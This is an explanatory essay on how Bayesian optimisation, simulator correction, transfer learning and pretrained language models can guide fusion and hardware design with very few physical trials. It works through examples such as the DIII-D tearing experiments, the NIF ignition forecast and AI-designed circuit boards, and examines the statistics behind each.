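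*In-Situ Inverse Design of a Plasma Metamaterial Beam Steering Device* (2026) describes an attempt to use Bayesian optimisation on a real device with 91 plasma discharges to control. The optimiser often jumped to very different configurations to explore them, so the results were noisy even as they slowly improved. The device also needed long warm-ups, sometimes misfired and drifted over time. The team got the optimisation loop to work, but acknowledged that having so many controls is "not ideal for Bayesian optimization".

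### Batches, safety limits and cheap tests

If several test rigs are free at once, the basic rule would send them all to the same setting, because the scores don't change until a result arrives. One solution is to update the scores as if each unfinished trial had already returned its predicted result. If the operators in the example had a second, identical machine after the first trial, it would test position 4 while the first machine tested position 2.

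Another solution is Thompson sampling. For each rig, the optimiser randomly draws one possible set of true results consistent with the data, then tests the setting that is best in that set. Chung, Char and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Contextual Bayesian Optimization for Nuclear Fusion*, did this with 20 parallel workers and a simulator that took about two hours to simulate 300 milliseconds of plasma. At that speed, 125 simulations would take about ten days one at a time, or half a day with 20 workers.

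Uncertain settings can be dangerous as well as informative. A common precaution is to build a second model that predicts a dangerous quantity, such as the force on a magnet. The optimiser can then choose only settings where even a pessimistic prediction, such as μ + 2σ, stays below the limit. It has to start from settings known to be safe and work outwards, so it may never reach a better region that lies beyond a dangerous one. A simulated plasma can't damage anything, so the study of the ARC-like plant penalised designs that exceeded a density limit instead of ruling them out.

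The safety limits can be wrong too. In the acknowledgements of *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Applications in Nuclear Fusion* (2023), Viraj Mehta thanks DIII-D's managers for not being angry after an experiment breached the vessel in March of that year. They changed the machine's operating limits to prevent a repeat.

Cheap tests can replace some expensive ones if their results are correlated. If the correlation is ρ, an exact result from the cheap test multiplies the uncertainty about the expensive one by √(1 − ρ²). A correlation of 0.9 cuts the uncertainty to 44%, but 0.5 cuts it only to 87%. Repeating the cheap test at the same setting doesn't help, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the difference between the two tests.

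An optimiser that mixes tests in this way is called multifidelity. It estimates how the two kinds of test correlate from settings where it has results from both, then weighs how much information each possible test would add against its cost. Wang, Chiang and colleagues (2024) developed one for laser fusion in *A multifidelity Bayesian optimization method for inertial confinement fusion design*. *Optimizing a HYDRA Test Problem* (Humane, 2024) studied how to tune such tools for a laser fusion simulator in which a design can have a few dozen parameters. Fast and slow simulations both inform the search. The same approach could combine simulations with real shots, and the saving would depend on how well the two agree.

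### Eight shots on DIII-D

Sonker, Capone and colleagues tested Bayesian optimisation on the real DIII-D tokamak in *Multi-Timescale Dynamics Model Bayesian Optimization for Plasma Stabilization in Tokamaks* (2025). They wanted to prevent tearing instabilities, in which the magnetic field forms islands that let energy escape. These instabilities can end in a disruption, a sudden loss of the plasma that can damage the walls. Heating the plasma with microwaves can prevent tearing, but researchers often struggle to find where to heat it and by how much.

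The team described the heating with a bell curve, so the optimiser had to choose only its centre, width and height. It maximised the time until a tearing instability began, because that time is more informative than whether an instability occurred.

Most of the knowledge came from a neural network that the team had trained on DIII-D data from 2010 to 2019. It simulated how the plasma would develop under each heating profile, and a separate classifier predicted when it would tear. This prediction served as the prior. A Gaussian process then learned how far the predictions were from the real results:

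predicted time = network's prediction + Gaussian process's correction

If the network predicts that the plasma will tear after 3 seconds and it tears after 2, the Gaussian process lowers the predictions for similar heating profiles but barely changes those for very different ones. The team had too little time and new data between shots to retrain the network, but they could update the Gaussian process in the few minutes available. They also gave it the heating that the machine had actually delivered, which could differ a lot from what they had requested.

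The team first compared methods by replaying 281 past shots, with each method choosing among heating profiles already tried. A Gaussian process without the network's prior took more than 500 steps to find good settings consistently, and the network alone didn't find them consistently.

The live test lasted two hours. The team recreated an earlier high-pressure shot that had torn, then changed the heating while keeping the other pre-programmed settings the same. The target pressure still varied somewhat between shots.

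| Shot | Target pressure (normalised) | Avoided tearing | Seconds stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.37 | Yes | 4.6 |
| 2 | 3.27 | Yes | 4.6 |
| 3 | 3.27 | No | 2.1 |
| 4 | 3.27 | No | 2.1 |
| 5 | 3.27 | Yes | 4.6 |
| 6 | 3.14 | No | 1.5 |
| 7 | 3.45 | No | 3.5 |
| 8 | 3.43 | Yes | 3.7 |

Half of the shots avoided tearing. The team compared them with 61 past shots that had very similar settings but where people had chosen the heating. 47 of those had torn, so 23% had succeeded. The paper reports the increase from 23% to 50% as a 117% improvement.

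This could easily be partly luck. If the true success rate was still 23%, the chance of four or more successes in eight shots would be about 9%. The 23% is itself an estimate from 61 past shots, and allowing for that raises the chance to about 12%. The eight results are compatible with a true success rate from about 16% to 84%. Sonker and colleagues acknowledge that eight shots are too few for statistical significance.

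One shot makes a big difference in a sample this small. The 9% would have dropped to 2% with five successes and risen to 27% with three. The team also found the last two shots tricky to classify. The past shots weren't a proper control group, because they came from other experiments, possibly with the machine in a different condition.

The live results also don't clearly show that the updates between shots helped. The first two shots succeeded, and the second four did no better than the first four. The replay is better evidence for the updates, but in it the optimiser could choose only from settings people had already tried.

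The team found heating profiles that kept the plasma stable for 4.6 seconds, about as long as a stable DIII-D shot normally lasts. Proving that they work reliably would take many more shots. If the true success rate was 50%, a test with 20 shots would have had about a 75% chance of showing a statistically significant improvement. At the same pace, those 20 shots would take five hours on DIII-D.

### The Optometrist algorithm

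Google and the fusion company Tri Alpha Energy, now called TAE Technologies, had already tried a simpler kind of search in 2015. Baltz, Trask and colleagues (2017), in *Achievement of Sustained Net Plasma Heating in a Fusion Experiment*, named it the Optometrist algorithm because it works like an eye test where the patient keeps choosing the better of two lenses. Their machine, C-2U, collided two blobs of plasma and heated the merged plasma with particle beams. It could fire a shot about every eight minutes.

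C-2U had more than 1,000 settings, which the team combined into fewer than 30. Starting from a reference shot, the algorithm changed these at random, and the machine fired with the new settings. A physicist then compared the two results, and the new shot became the reference unless the physicist judged it worse. The algorithm also adjusted the size of its random steps to keep the acceptance rate at a suitable level. It used no Gaussian process and made no predictions.

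The team used a person to judge the shots because it had no agreed formula for a good plasma. *So there I was, firing a megawatt plasma collider at work* (Baltz, 2017) reports that even Tri Alpha's physicists disagreed about what made a plasma good. The team first tried to keep the plasma stable for longer. Then the operator noticed that the plasma's total energy rose briefly in some shots, and the team started trying to increase that instead. An optimiser with a fixed score for stability could have passed over those shots.

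After 150 shots over seven days, plus about 40 to set the daily references, the team found settings where the beams heated the plasma faster than it lost energy. This lasted only about two milliseconds and didn't mean that fusion was producing net energy, but it was a first for the machine, and the team reproduced it more than ten times. It's unclear how much the algorithm helped, because experts working without it might also have found good settings in 150 shots.

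The physicist could also reject settings that gave an excellent plasma but were likely to damage the machine. This was a partial safeguard, because some dangerous combinations became apparent only after the machine fired.

### Newer work with few shots

In *Automated experimental design of safe rampdowns via probabilistic machine learning*, Mehta, Barr and colleagues (2024) ran trials that needed almost no extra machine time. They studied the rampdown, the end of a shot, when operators reduce the current and heating. Other scientists at DIII-D mostly needed data from the middle of their shots, so the team could use the ends. The team tried 16 rampdown designs in 41 shots over eight days in 2022.

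Each design had nine parameters, and the team couldn't find a kernel that made a Gaussian process predict well. The team used neural networks and decision trees instead, and measured part of the uncertainty by how much the predictions of different versions of a model differed. In the 29 shots with complete data, the average current when the plasma disrupted was 134 kiloamps, compared with 336 kiloamps in about 11,000 other shots. A lower current makes a disruption less harmful. But the team couldn't control the state of the plasma when each rampdown began, so some of the difference may have come from easier starting conditions.

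In *Learning Plasma Dynamics and Robust Rampdown Trajectories with Predict-First Experiments at TCV*, Wang, Pau and colleagues (2025) built more physics into their model. They trained it on 311 past rampdowns, only five of them from the high-performance plasmas they were targeting, and used it to design new rampdowns before trying them on the machine. The live experiment took nine shots, two of which were used to fix a software problem. In the last two shots, the team raised the plasma current by 20%, to a level for which it had no rampdown data from this kind of plasma, and both ended safely. This is encouraging for new machines, whose operators will raise the power in small steps, but two successes are weak evidence of reliability.

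Experts can also supply some of the missing information. In *Human-in-the-Loop Meta Bayesian Optimization for Fusion Energy and Scientific Applications*, Luna Gutierrez, Ghorbanpour and colleagues (2026) trained a model on related laser fusion tasks, then had physicists choose between two suggested settings before each trial. Their method found the best laser pulse in four simulated trials, compared with nine for the other methods. The team altered the simulator's physics to imitate the difference between simulation and reality, but a real laser may differ in other ways.

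Operators' notes are another source of information for choosing tests. In *Bayesian Optimization with Rich Auxiliary Information via LLMs* (Karagözlü, Sonker and colleagues, 2026), a language model read the notes from past DIII-D shots, which mention things like equipment failures, and suggested where the best heating settings might be. The optimiser gave these suggestions less weight as results accumulated. In replays of the same 281 past shots, this method typically lost less stable time than the alternatives, but the team didn't test it on the live machine.

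### Searching a space that people chose

All of these methods depend on people to decide what to search. At DIII-D, the team chose to work on heating, reduced it to three numbers and decided to maximise the time until tearing. The optimiser could find a better heating profile, but it couldn't have proposed a new kind of heater or a different vessel shape. It also couldn't have changed its goal, as the people running C-2U did when they noticed the rise in energy.

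The optimiser's knowledge is also narrow. The Gaussian process from the eight shots describes one kind of plasma in DIII-D. A hardware change there could make it outdated, and it would not help with a different machine, such as a rocket engine. Luna Gutierrez and colleagues trained a model that does transfer knowledge between laser fusion tasks, but those tasks were versions of one simulation with different physics settings.

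The heating-beam example used four trials to search five positions of a single setting. A programme that can build only four fusion devices would have the same number of trials, so its engineers would have to make almost every other design decision before the search began.

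## Training on simulations and earlier machines, then correcting with real data

Data from four fusion devices might be enough to correct an AI system that had already learned plasma physics from simulations, though it would be too little to train one from scratch. In this approach, engineers first train a model on thousands of simulated designs or on records from earlier machines. They then run a few real trials to measure the simulation gap, which is the difference between how a design behaves in simulation and in reality, and use those measurements to correct the model.

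The gap between a simulator's predictions and real results is often simpler than the physics, so it takes less data to learn. Suppose a simulator predicts that two designs will release 10 and 12 megajoules, and real tests give 8 and 10. Subtracting 2 from each prediction matches both results. Multiplying each by 0.8 gives 8 and 9.6, which also fits if the measurements are only accurate to about 5%. For a third design with a predicted 13 megajoules, the two corrections give 11 and 10.4, so it hardly matters which is right. For a design with a predicted 50, they give 48 and 40, and the two tests aren't enough to tell which is right.

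### Ways to correct a simulator

Bayesian calibration adds the correction as a separate term. In a popular version by the statisticians Kennedy and O'Hagan,

measurement = simulation(x) + δ(x) + noise

Here x is the design and δ(x) is the simulation gap for that design. (The eight-shot experiment on DIII-D similarly added a correction to a neural network's predictions.) An engineer chooses the form of δ and fits its numbers to the real trials. With nine design settings, a gap that varies linearly with each setting has ten unknown numbers. Allowing for curves and interactions between pairs of settings raises that to 55.

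In *Transfer learning to model inertial confinement fusion experiments*, Humbird, Peterson and McClarren (2018) had nine settings to account for but only 23 real shots, from the Omega laser in New York state. They first trained neural networks, which process their input in a series of layers, on 30,000 crude simulations that took ten minutes each. They then corrected the networks by retraining only some of the layers, a method known as transfer learning. They froze the first three layers, which kept most of what the networks had learned, and retrained the last two on better simulations and then on the real shots. The better simulations took ten hours each, so running 30,000 of them one at a time would have taken 34 years. The team used only 23, one for each real shot.

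They used a simple formula to show why the middle step can help. The "real" result was xeᵃˣ, the crude simulator gave x, and the better one gave x + ax². If x and a are both 1, these equal 2.72, 1 and 2, so the better simulator leaves a smaller gap to correct. Networks trained on the crude simulator's results and then on 25 real ones explained 95.4% of the variation in the results. Adding 50 results from the better simulator in between raised that to 98.1%, close to the 99.4% from training on 100 real results.

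NIF's experiments are harder to learn from because they have so many settings that it is difficult to find more than a dozen experiments that differ in only ten of them. Humbird, Peterson and colleagues (2021), in *Cognitive simulation models for inertial confinement fusion*, therefore trained a network to correct the simulator's outputs instead of learning what each setting does. The network first learned from 160,000 simulations how measurements such as temperature and neutron yield vary together. The team then retrained its last two layers on real experiments and tested it on the seven most recent ones, which were left out of the training data.

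| Measurement | Error of simulation alone | Error after retraining on 20 shots |
|---|---|---|
| Time of peak fusion | 9% | 4% |
| Duration of fusion | 50% | 14% |
| Deuterium–tritium neutron yield (logarithm) | 73% | 3% |
| Temperature from deuterium–tritium reactions | 200% | 7% |
| Deuterium–deuterium neutron yield (logarithm) | 87% | 7% |
| Temperature from deuterium–deuterium reactions | 300% | 7% |
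| Neutron scattering, which indicates fuel compression | 14% | 8% |

The errors stopped falling after about 15 to 20 shots, which is encouraging for a field with so few trials. But the simulations were a very poor starting point, and many of the shots had similar results, so some of the improvement may have come from learning what a typical NIF shot looks like.

Randomising the simulator means varying its uncertain parts from run to run, so that the controller learns to handle a range of possible machines. The trainer then doesn't have to measure exactly how the simulation differs from the real machine. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) describes a controller trained this way. Each simulated run began with different plasma temperatures and impurity levels, and with coil currents up to 100 amps from their usual values. This method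 needs real data mainly to set the ranges, and real shots can then be used to test the controller. The DIII-D controller was less precise in conditions outside its training range.

### The forecast for the first ignition shot

The most famous result of the three-step method is a forecast for NIF's shot of 5 December 2022, the first fusion experiment to release more energy than the laser delivered. *Predicting fusion ignition at the National Ignition Facility with physics-informed deep learning* (Spears, Brandon and colleagues, 2025), published in Science, describes the model.

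It depended on a run of disappointing experiments. In August 2021, a NIF shot released 1.35 megajoules from 1.9 megajoules of laser light. Attempts to repeat it released at most half as much, according to Physics World's *National Ignition Facility's laser fusion milestone ignites debate*. The design was the same each time, so the repeats showed how much variations in the targets and the laser could change the result from shot to shot.

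*Machine Learning Enabled Quantitative Prediction of the First-Ever Igniting Inertial Confinement Fusion* (Kustowski, Gaffney and colleagues, 2023) describes how the team turned this into a forecast. They simulated the implosion of the fuel capsule about 30,000 times, varying eight inputs such as lopsided compression and the mixing of capsule material into the fuel. The published model used about 150,000 simulations in total. They then trained a neural network to reproduce the results. They needed this fast approximation, called a surrogate model, because the next step took about a million predictions.

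In that step, the team used Bayesian inference to search for combinations of the eight inputs that would reproduce the measurements from the August 2021 shot and three repeats. The search moved randomly through the combinations but spent most of its time on those that fitted well. Combining the results gave what Humbird described to Gizmodo as "a distribution of things that go wrong".

The new design had a thicker capsule wall and 2.05 megajoules of laser energy. The team could have as little as two weeks to make a forecast, so it ran only dozens of new simulations and used them to retrain the surrogate. It then calculated the yield for many combinations of flaws drawn from the distribution and took the share of yields above 2.05 megajoules as the probability of ignition.

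This method attributes every disappointing result to flaws in the eight inputs. If the simulator's physics is also wrong, some of the flaws the method finds won't be real, and the forecast may fail for a design that depends on the physics in a different way.

Physicists designed the shot by traditional methods and used machine learning only for predictions, according to FedScoop's *Machine-learning models predicted ignition in fusion breakthrough experiment*.

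### Was it 50% or 74%?

The project has given different probabilities at different times:

| Source of the forecast | December 2022 design | August 2021 design |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis finished in late November 2022 | 50.2% | 17.3% |
| Talk in November 2023 | 48% | 7% |
| Paper in August 2025 | 74% | 0.5% |

Before the shot, the team forecast about a 50% chance of ignition. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *High-performance computing, AI and cognitive simulation helped LLNL conquer fusion ignition* gives the figure as 50.2% and reports that the team showed its results to the laboratory's leaders a few days before the shot. The laboratory's director, Kim Budil, told reporters the week after the shot that the forecast had been better than 50%, and the abstract of a later talk at Imperial College London, *Predicting fusion ignition*, puts it at around 50%.

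The Science paper's abstract describes a probability "greater than 70%" as a prediction made before the experiment. But Humbird, one of its co-authors, told Gizmodo that later changes to the model's physics had raised the figure from 50% to 70%. The 74% therefore almost certainly comes from a version of the model that the team revised after the shot. The changes may well have improved the model, but the team made them knowing how both designs had performed, and the published figures are closer to the actual results than the original ones.

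A 50% forecast fits success and failure equally well, so the ignition is weak evidence that 50% was right. It is better evidence against a low forecast, because success would have been seven times less likely if the true chance had been 7% than if it had been 50%. The yield was a harder test, since the team had projected two to three times the 2021 record, or about 2.7 to 4.1 megajoules. The shot released 3.15 megajoules. As Humbird said at the time, one good prediction doesn't validate a model.

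The forecast was also for a fairly small step from an earlier attempt. In September 2022, a shot had already used 2.05 megajoules of laser energy and released 1.2 megajoules. Slides from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory list only one difference between that shot and the December one, an adjustment to the symmetry of the implosion.

The second ignition came in July 2023, after months of near-misses, according to *‘We repeated ignition’* (Baker, 2023). By December 2023, NIF had achieved ignition in four of its last six attempts, according to NucNet. That count appears to include the first success, which would leave three successes in the next five attempts. If each attempt has a 50% chance of success, the probability of exactly three successes in five attempts is 31%. It is 27% if each attempt has a 74% chance, and 0.3% if each has a 7% chance.

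The later shots therefore support the claim that the new design was much better than the old one, but they can't show whether 50% or 74% was closer. Distinguishing between those figures would take about 30 attempts with one design, more than NIF makes in a year with all its designs. The shots also weren't exact repeats. One success used 2.2 megajoules of laser energy and released 3.4, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2024). Kustowski and colleagues say that later shots at 2.05 megajoules validated the forecast, but a forecast this broad is compatible with many results.

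Their talk also gave forecasts for three untested designs. The best had a 93% chance of ignition, and the middle half of its predicted yields ran from 6.0 to 9.9 megajoules. NIF's record was 5.2 megajoules until April 2025, so before then it had either not fired that design or got a yield below that range. Brunton (2026) reports in *National Ignition Facility Update* that the two shots with the highest gains so far used a new type of capsule. Humbird, Gaffney and Kur's 2024 abstract, *Predicting performance variability of National Ignition Facility experiments*, still described truly predictive models as a challenge.

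### Controllers trained in simulation

An AI system relies more on simulation when it learns to control a tokamak, because simulation provides the practice runs as well as the forecasts. *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave, Felici and colleagues, 2022) describes the landmark example, a controller for the TCV tokamak. The controller operated all 19 of the machine's magnetic coils and held the plasma in several shapes, including two separate plasmas at once.

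To narrow the simulation gap, the team varied plasma properties that it couldn't determine precisely and used the reward to steer the controller away from conditions that the simulator modelled badly. Avoiding those conditions would hinder a search for new kinds of plasma, because simulators often model the most interesting conditions badly.

Later projects have taken on harder control problems, and some have replaced the physics simulator with a model learned from past shots. In *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024) trained a DIII-D controller in such a model to keep the pressure high without triggering tearing. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Plasma Control in Nuclear Fusion* (2026) introduces a benchmark for controllers that learn only from recorded data. Its four tasks are to control how rotation, density, temperature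 and pressure vary across the plasma.

Good results in simulation don't always carry over to real machines. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Rotation Profile Control in Tokamaks* (2026) reports that a controller followed its rotation targets closely in simulation. On a real tokamak, it moved the plasma towards the targets but settled some distance away. Much of the gap came from the sensors rather than the plasma. The simulation used smooth rotation estimates calculated after each shot, while the real controller had to use rougher estimates made during the shot. The learned model also left out delays in the heating and other equipment.

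Control engineers have long used integral action to correct persistent errors. The controller adds up its error over time and pushes harder until the error disappears. If an unmodelled force holds the plasma one centimetre too low, integral action will eventually cancel the force without anyone identifying it. This needs no extra trials, but it needs an accurate sensor, because if the sensor reads one centimetre too high, the controller will hold the plasma one centimetre too low.

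*Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (2026) combines integral action with a simulator rebuilt from the machine's real shots. The team tested the effects of imperfect measurements and limited actuators in simulation before trying the controller on the machine, where it kept the plasma's height stable over several shots.

SPARC has not been switched on yet, so it has no shots from which to rebuild a simulator. Axios' *Google DeepMind partners with fusion startup* (2025) reported that Commonwealth Fusion Systems and Google DeepMind announced in October 2025 that they would use TORAX, DeepMind's open-source plasma simulator, to optimise SPARC's operation before switching it on. They also plan to test AI for operating the machine. Some Commonwealth researchers took part in the TCV rampdown experiments by Wang and colleagues, in which the model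 had to predict shots at a higher current than in its training data. Predictions for SPARC will have to extrapolate much further.

### Predicting a large tokamak from smaller ones

Designers can also use data from older machines directly. One of the most important properties of a tokamak is its energy confinement time, which is the heat stored in the plasma divided by the heating power needed to maintain it. Physicists gathered more than a thousand measurements from about a dozen tokamaks, and in the late 1990s they fitted this formula to them:

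τ = 0.0562 × I^0.93 × B^0.15 × P^−0.69 × n^0.41 × M^0.19 × R^1.97 × ε^0.58 × κ^0.78

τ is the confinement time in seconds, I is the plasma current in millions of amps, B is the magnetic field in teslas, and P is the heating power in megawatts. n is the density in units of 10¹⁹ particles per cubic metre, M is the average mass of the fuel atoms relative to hydrogen, and R is the radius of the ring in metres. The other two describe the plasma's shape: ε is its thickness relative to the ring, and κ is its height relative to its width.

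Physicists call a formula like this a scaling law. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so ordinary linear regression can find the exponents. Doubling the heating power cuts the confinement time by 38%, while doubling the radius alone almost quadruples it. For ITER's planned values, including a current of 15 million amps and a radius of 6.2 metres, the formula gives a confinement time of about 3.6 seconds, well beyond anything in the original data.

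The thousand measurements come from a dozen machines, so they cover only a dozen sizes. Large tokamaks also tend to have large currents, so the regression can't easily separate the effect of size from that of current. Geert Verdoolaege and colleagues refitted the law in 2021 with newer data. In the version they studied most closely, the exponent for the radius was only slightly above 1, compared with nearly 2 in the old law.

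The predicted confinement time for ITER fell only somewhat, because other exponents changed too. The two laws roughly agree on ITER because it combines a larger size with a larger current, following the pattern of earlier tokamaks. The laws would disagree much more about a large machine with a small current. An AI system that used either law to explore unusual designs could go badly wrong, especially because a search for the best design tends to select designs whose performance the law overestimates.

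Small errors in predicting confinement can also have large effects. SPARC's designers calculated in 2020 that its fusion power would be about 11 times the external heating if its confinement matched the 1998 law, but only a little over twice the heating if confinement was 30% worse. Individual measurements typically differ from the law by about 15%, so a 30% shortfall would be unusual but plausible.

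### Plasmas that heat themselves

Correction works best near the data that it came from, and no tokamak has yet produced a plasma that mostly heats itself. When deuterium and tritium fuse, about a fifth of the energy goes to helium nuclei, which can stay in the plasma and heat it. If Q is the fusion power divided by the external heating power, the share of the heating that comes from fusion is

Q / (Q + 5)

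JET's best result, in 1997, was a Q of about 0.67, so fusion supplied about 12% of the heating. ITER's target is a Q of 10, at which fusion would supply 67%.

At JET, cutting the external heating by 10% immediately reduced the total heating by about 9%. At ITER's target, the same cut would reduce it by only about 3%. A controller trained on JET's shots would therefore predict about three times the actual immediate effect when it changed ITER's external heating. Any change in the plasma's temperature would also change the fusion rate, and with it the heating. A simulator can include this feedback, but nobody has been able to measure in a tokamak how accurately it does so.

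Laser fusion has already reached this regime, and the 2022 forecast was correct there. But the team had real data from very close to the shot it was predicting. NIF had produced its first mainly self-heated plasma by 2021, the August 2021 shot was already on the threshold of ignition, and the laser energy then rose by only 8%. Even at NIF, *Learning interpretable ICF hot spot models with deep learning* warns that at higher yields the hottest part of the fuel now changes so fast that the assumptions behind simple models may no longer hold.

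The laboratory plans a much bigger step for NIF's next upgrade, raising the laser energy to 2.6 megajoules. It expects yields above 30 megajoules, more than three times the record. If funding continues, the upgraded laser will start operating in 2032, and until then nobody can check this yield prediction at full energy.

More simulations don't help with physics that the simulator leaves out. *Cognitive Simulation* (2022), from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, points out that models can't include physics that nobody has discovered yet. A surrogate trained on 150,000 simulations has the same omissions as one trained on 1,000, but it may look more reliable because it matches the simulator more closely. *Causal Multi-fidelity Surrogate Forward and Inverse Models for ICF Implosions* (2025), from Los Alamos, also argues that many laser fusion surrogates are "under-constrained", meaning that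 the data leave too many possible answers open.

SPARC's planned build-up from low power should reduce the risk. Fusion would supply 17% of the heating at a Q of 1, 29% at a Q of 2, and half at a Q of 5. The operators could measure the gap between simulation and experiment at each stage and correct the model before going further.

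## What general pretrained models bring to a new engineering problem

A simulator covers one kind of machine, whereas a large language model's pretraining data cover nearly all of them, in sources such as textbooks, patents, datasheets and accident reports. Companies then train the model on millions of mathematics and programming tasks that a computer can check. If this training lets the model predict well enough which designs will work, an engineering programme might need only a few physical trials.

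### Reading in place of testing

A pretrained model has already learned from the results of other people's trials. Picking one design out of a million takes about 20 bits of information, and a pass-or-fail trial supplies at most one bit. Each time the model can use that knowledge to rule out half of the remaining designs, engineers need one less bit from their own tests.

| Designs still plausible after reading | Bits saved by reading | Bits left for trials |
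|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 0 | 19.9 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 16 | 15.9 | 4.0 |

A programme that can build four devices therefore needs a model that can narrow the million designs down to 16. This is easier if more than one design works. If 1,000 of the million work, finding one takes about 10 bits, so the model's pretraining would have to supply only six of them.

Four trials are enough for 16 designs only if each trial rules out half of the remaining designs. Testing the designs one at a time would take eight or nine trials on average. To need only four, the engineers would have to learn from the first failure that seven other designs would also fail, perhaps because all eight use the same magnet joint. Pretraining on text also helps here, because a model trained on explanations of why joints fail can identify which designs share the weakness.

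Pretraining can also mislead the search. Suppose the model gives a 90% chance that the right design is in a set of 1,000, and spreads the other 10% evenly over the remaining designs. If the right design is in the set, finding it takes 10.1 bits. If it isn't, finding it takes 23.3 bits, which is more than a model without pretraining would need. Pretraining saves 8.5 bits on average if the set contains the right design nine times out of ten. If the set contains it less than about a quarter of the time, the programme would be better off without the model's prior.

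### Changing the model or changing the design

A test result can improve either the model or the design it is working on. In weight learning, the trainer adjusts the model's parameters, or weights, as in DeepSeek's training run, which changes how the model behaves on later tasks. In within-task learning, the weights stay the same, and the model reads the test report, works out what went wrong and revises the design. The lesson is only in the text the model is working from, so the next project doesn't benefit unless someone passes that text on.

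Four devices are far too few to train a model's weights from rewards. DeepSeek's method compares 16 attempts at each question, so four devices would supply only a quarter of the first group. If the model instead learns within the task, the same four devices allow three informed revisions, each of which can use the whole sensor record.

One well-known experiment seems to show that training a model's weights can work with very little data. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), Yiping Wang and colleagues trained a small mathematics model on a single problem, about how fast the wind must blow to put a certain pressure on a sail. The model's accuracy on a set of 500 competition problems rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, about the same as after training on roughly 1,200 problems. Much of the gain came from putting answers in the right format,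 but 8.6 percentage points came from other improvements.

Training on the single sail problem still took many trials. Each training step used 128 copies of the problem, and the model wrote eight answers to each copy, so a thousand steps would take about a million scored answers. The engineering equivalent would be building a million generators to the same brief.

The experiment is better evidence for the strength of the prior. The model couldn't have learned competition mathematics from one question about a sail, so it must already have had most of the skill. *Spurious Rewards* (2025), by Rulin Shao and colleagues, reports that a larger model from the same family improved by 21 points on the same test when trained with random rewards, compared with 29 points for correct rewards. Random rewards often didn't improve models from other families. A little training can apparently bring out what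 a model learned in pretraining, but it can't supply facts about neutron damage that nobody has measured.

### Learning from written reports

GEPA, the method that rewrites a model's instructions instead of changing its weights, shows how much a model can learn from a written account of each attempt. The model tries a few tasks at a time. A language model then reads the transcripts and any error messages, and writes new instructions that address what went wrong. If the new instructions do better on the same few tasks, GEPA scores them on a larger validation set. It keeps every version that does best on at least one task in that set, so it doesn't lose a version with an unusual strength.

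Most of GEPA's attempts went into this scoring. If we count only the attempts it learned from, GEPA matched reinforcement learning's best validation scores after 6 to 179 attempts, depending on the task. It also helped a model write code for an AMD chip whose design was unfamiliar to the model. The code's average use of the chip's vector-processing capacity rose from about 4% to about 30%.

A fusion programme can afford about six attempts, but not the extra attempts needed for validation scoring. Without them, an engineering team couldn't tell a real lesson from an overreaction to one bad weld.

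Revising a design in response to test results is a separate skill, and models haven't always had it. In *LLMs for Engineering* (2025), Toby Simonds connected language models to a simulator of high-powered rockets, the kind that hobbyists and student teams fly. The models had to design rockets that would reach a target altitude or, in a harder task, land at a chosen spot. Their first designs showed sound engineering knowledge, but they struggled to improve them using the simulation results and levelled off below human experts. Simonds then used reinforcement learning in the simulator to train a seven-billion-parameter model, which outperformed both the leading models and the experts.

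This evidence suggests that what a model learned from text was enough for a first draft of a design, and that further improvement came from training its weights on simulated flights, which cost almost nothing. But the leading models in the study date from early 2025, and more recent ones have handled results from real equipment well.

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *LabEvolver*, put a language model in charge of a robot arm in a chemistry laboratory without changing the model's weights. After each trial, the system wrote notes on what had worked or failed and in what conditions, and it looked up the relevant notes before the next trial. After 40 practice pours of 20 grams of water, its average error was 0.08 grams, compared with 0.13 for a controller that people had tuned, and it poured almost twice as fast. It then found settings for other amounts and for sugar solution and olive oil,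 and 41 of 43 test pours came within 0.2 grams of the target.

The same team asked three models to bring a solution to pH 5. All three failed when they acted on prior knowledge alone, although the chemistry is standard textbook material. All three succeeded when they could reason about each measurement before the next step, and they needed to add liquid 5.7 times on average. With notes from earlier trials, the average fell to 2.3. The team appears to have run each combination only once, so some of the difference may be luck. People also wrote the robot's basic skills and safety rules.

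Forty pours is a small number for training a model's weights, but it is ten times as many trials as the four-device programme gets, and a bad pour wastes only some water.

### Circuit boards that worked first time

The best evidence that a pretrained model can get hardware right with very few trials comes from electronics. Anthropic's *Claude can design electronic prototypes from start to finish* (2026) describes three devices designed by the company's Claude Fable 5.2 model: a speakerphone, a voice-assistant hub and a handheld virtual pet. The circuit-board maker Diode Computers built them, and the circuits worked without any fixes.

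The instructions were short. Those for the speakerphone described a disc that connects by USB-C, with microphones, a speaker, Bluetooth and a built-in antenna. According to Diario TI's *Claude pasa del código al hardware*, the model then wrote the specifications, drew the circuit, placed the components, routed the copper tracks, designed a 3D-printable case and wrote the device's software. Each board was ready to manufacture in less than a day. Diode's engineers contributed little beyond prompts such as "continue" and the occasional question.

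Three successes out of three is a small sample, but if the team tried no other devices, the true success rate for similar ones is probably above 37%, because a lower rate would produce three straight successes less than 5% of the time. A year earlier, the boards Diode was getting from Claude models were 95% complete but still unusable.

Much of what changed was training on cheap digital tasks. Anthropic's *Making Claude a better electrical engineer* describes an earlier project with Diode on reference designs, the standard supporting circuits that a chip needs to run. The model wrote these designs in a programming language for circuits, which makes them much easier to check than drawings. Fable 5.2 scored 69% on Diode's test of placing and connecting components, compared with 25% for Fable 5. The higher score on this digital test coincided with the working boards, as one would expect if the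 skill carries over to physical hardware.

Circuit boards are an unusually favourable case, however. A chip's manufacturer has already tested it and published its behaviour in a datasheet, so a board designer mostly combines parts that others have tested. menow.fr's *Claude a conçu trois appareils électroniques* points out that nobody had yet done electrical validation, thermal tests, antenna tuning or certification on the prototypes. Claude also had no connection to the measuring instruments, so the project shows much more about what the model already knew than about its ability to learn from tests.

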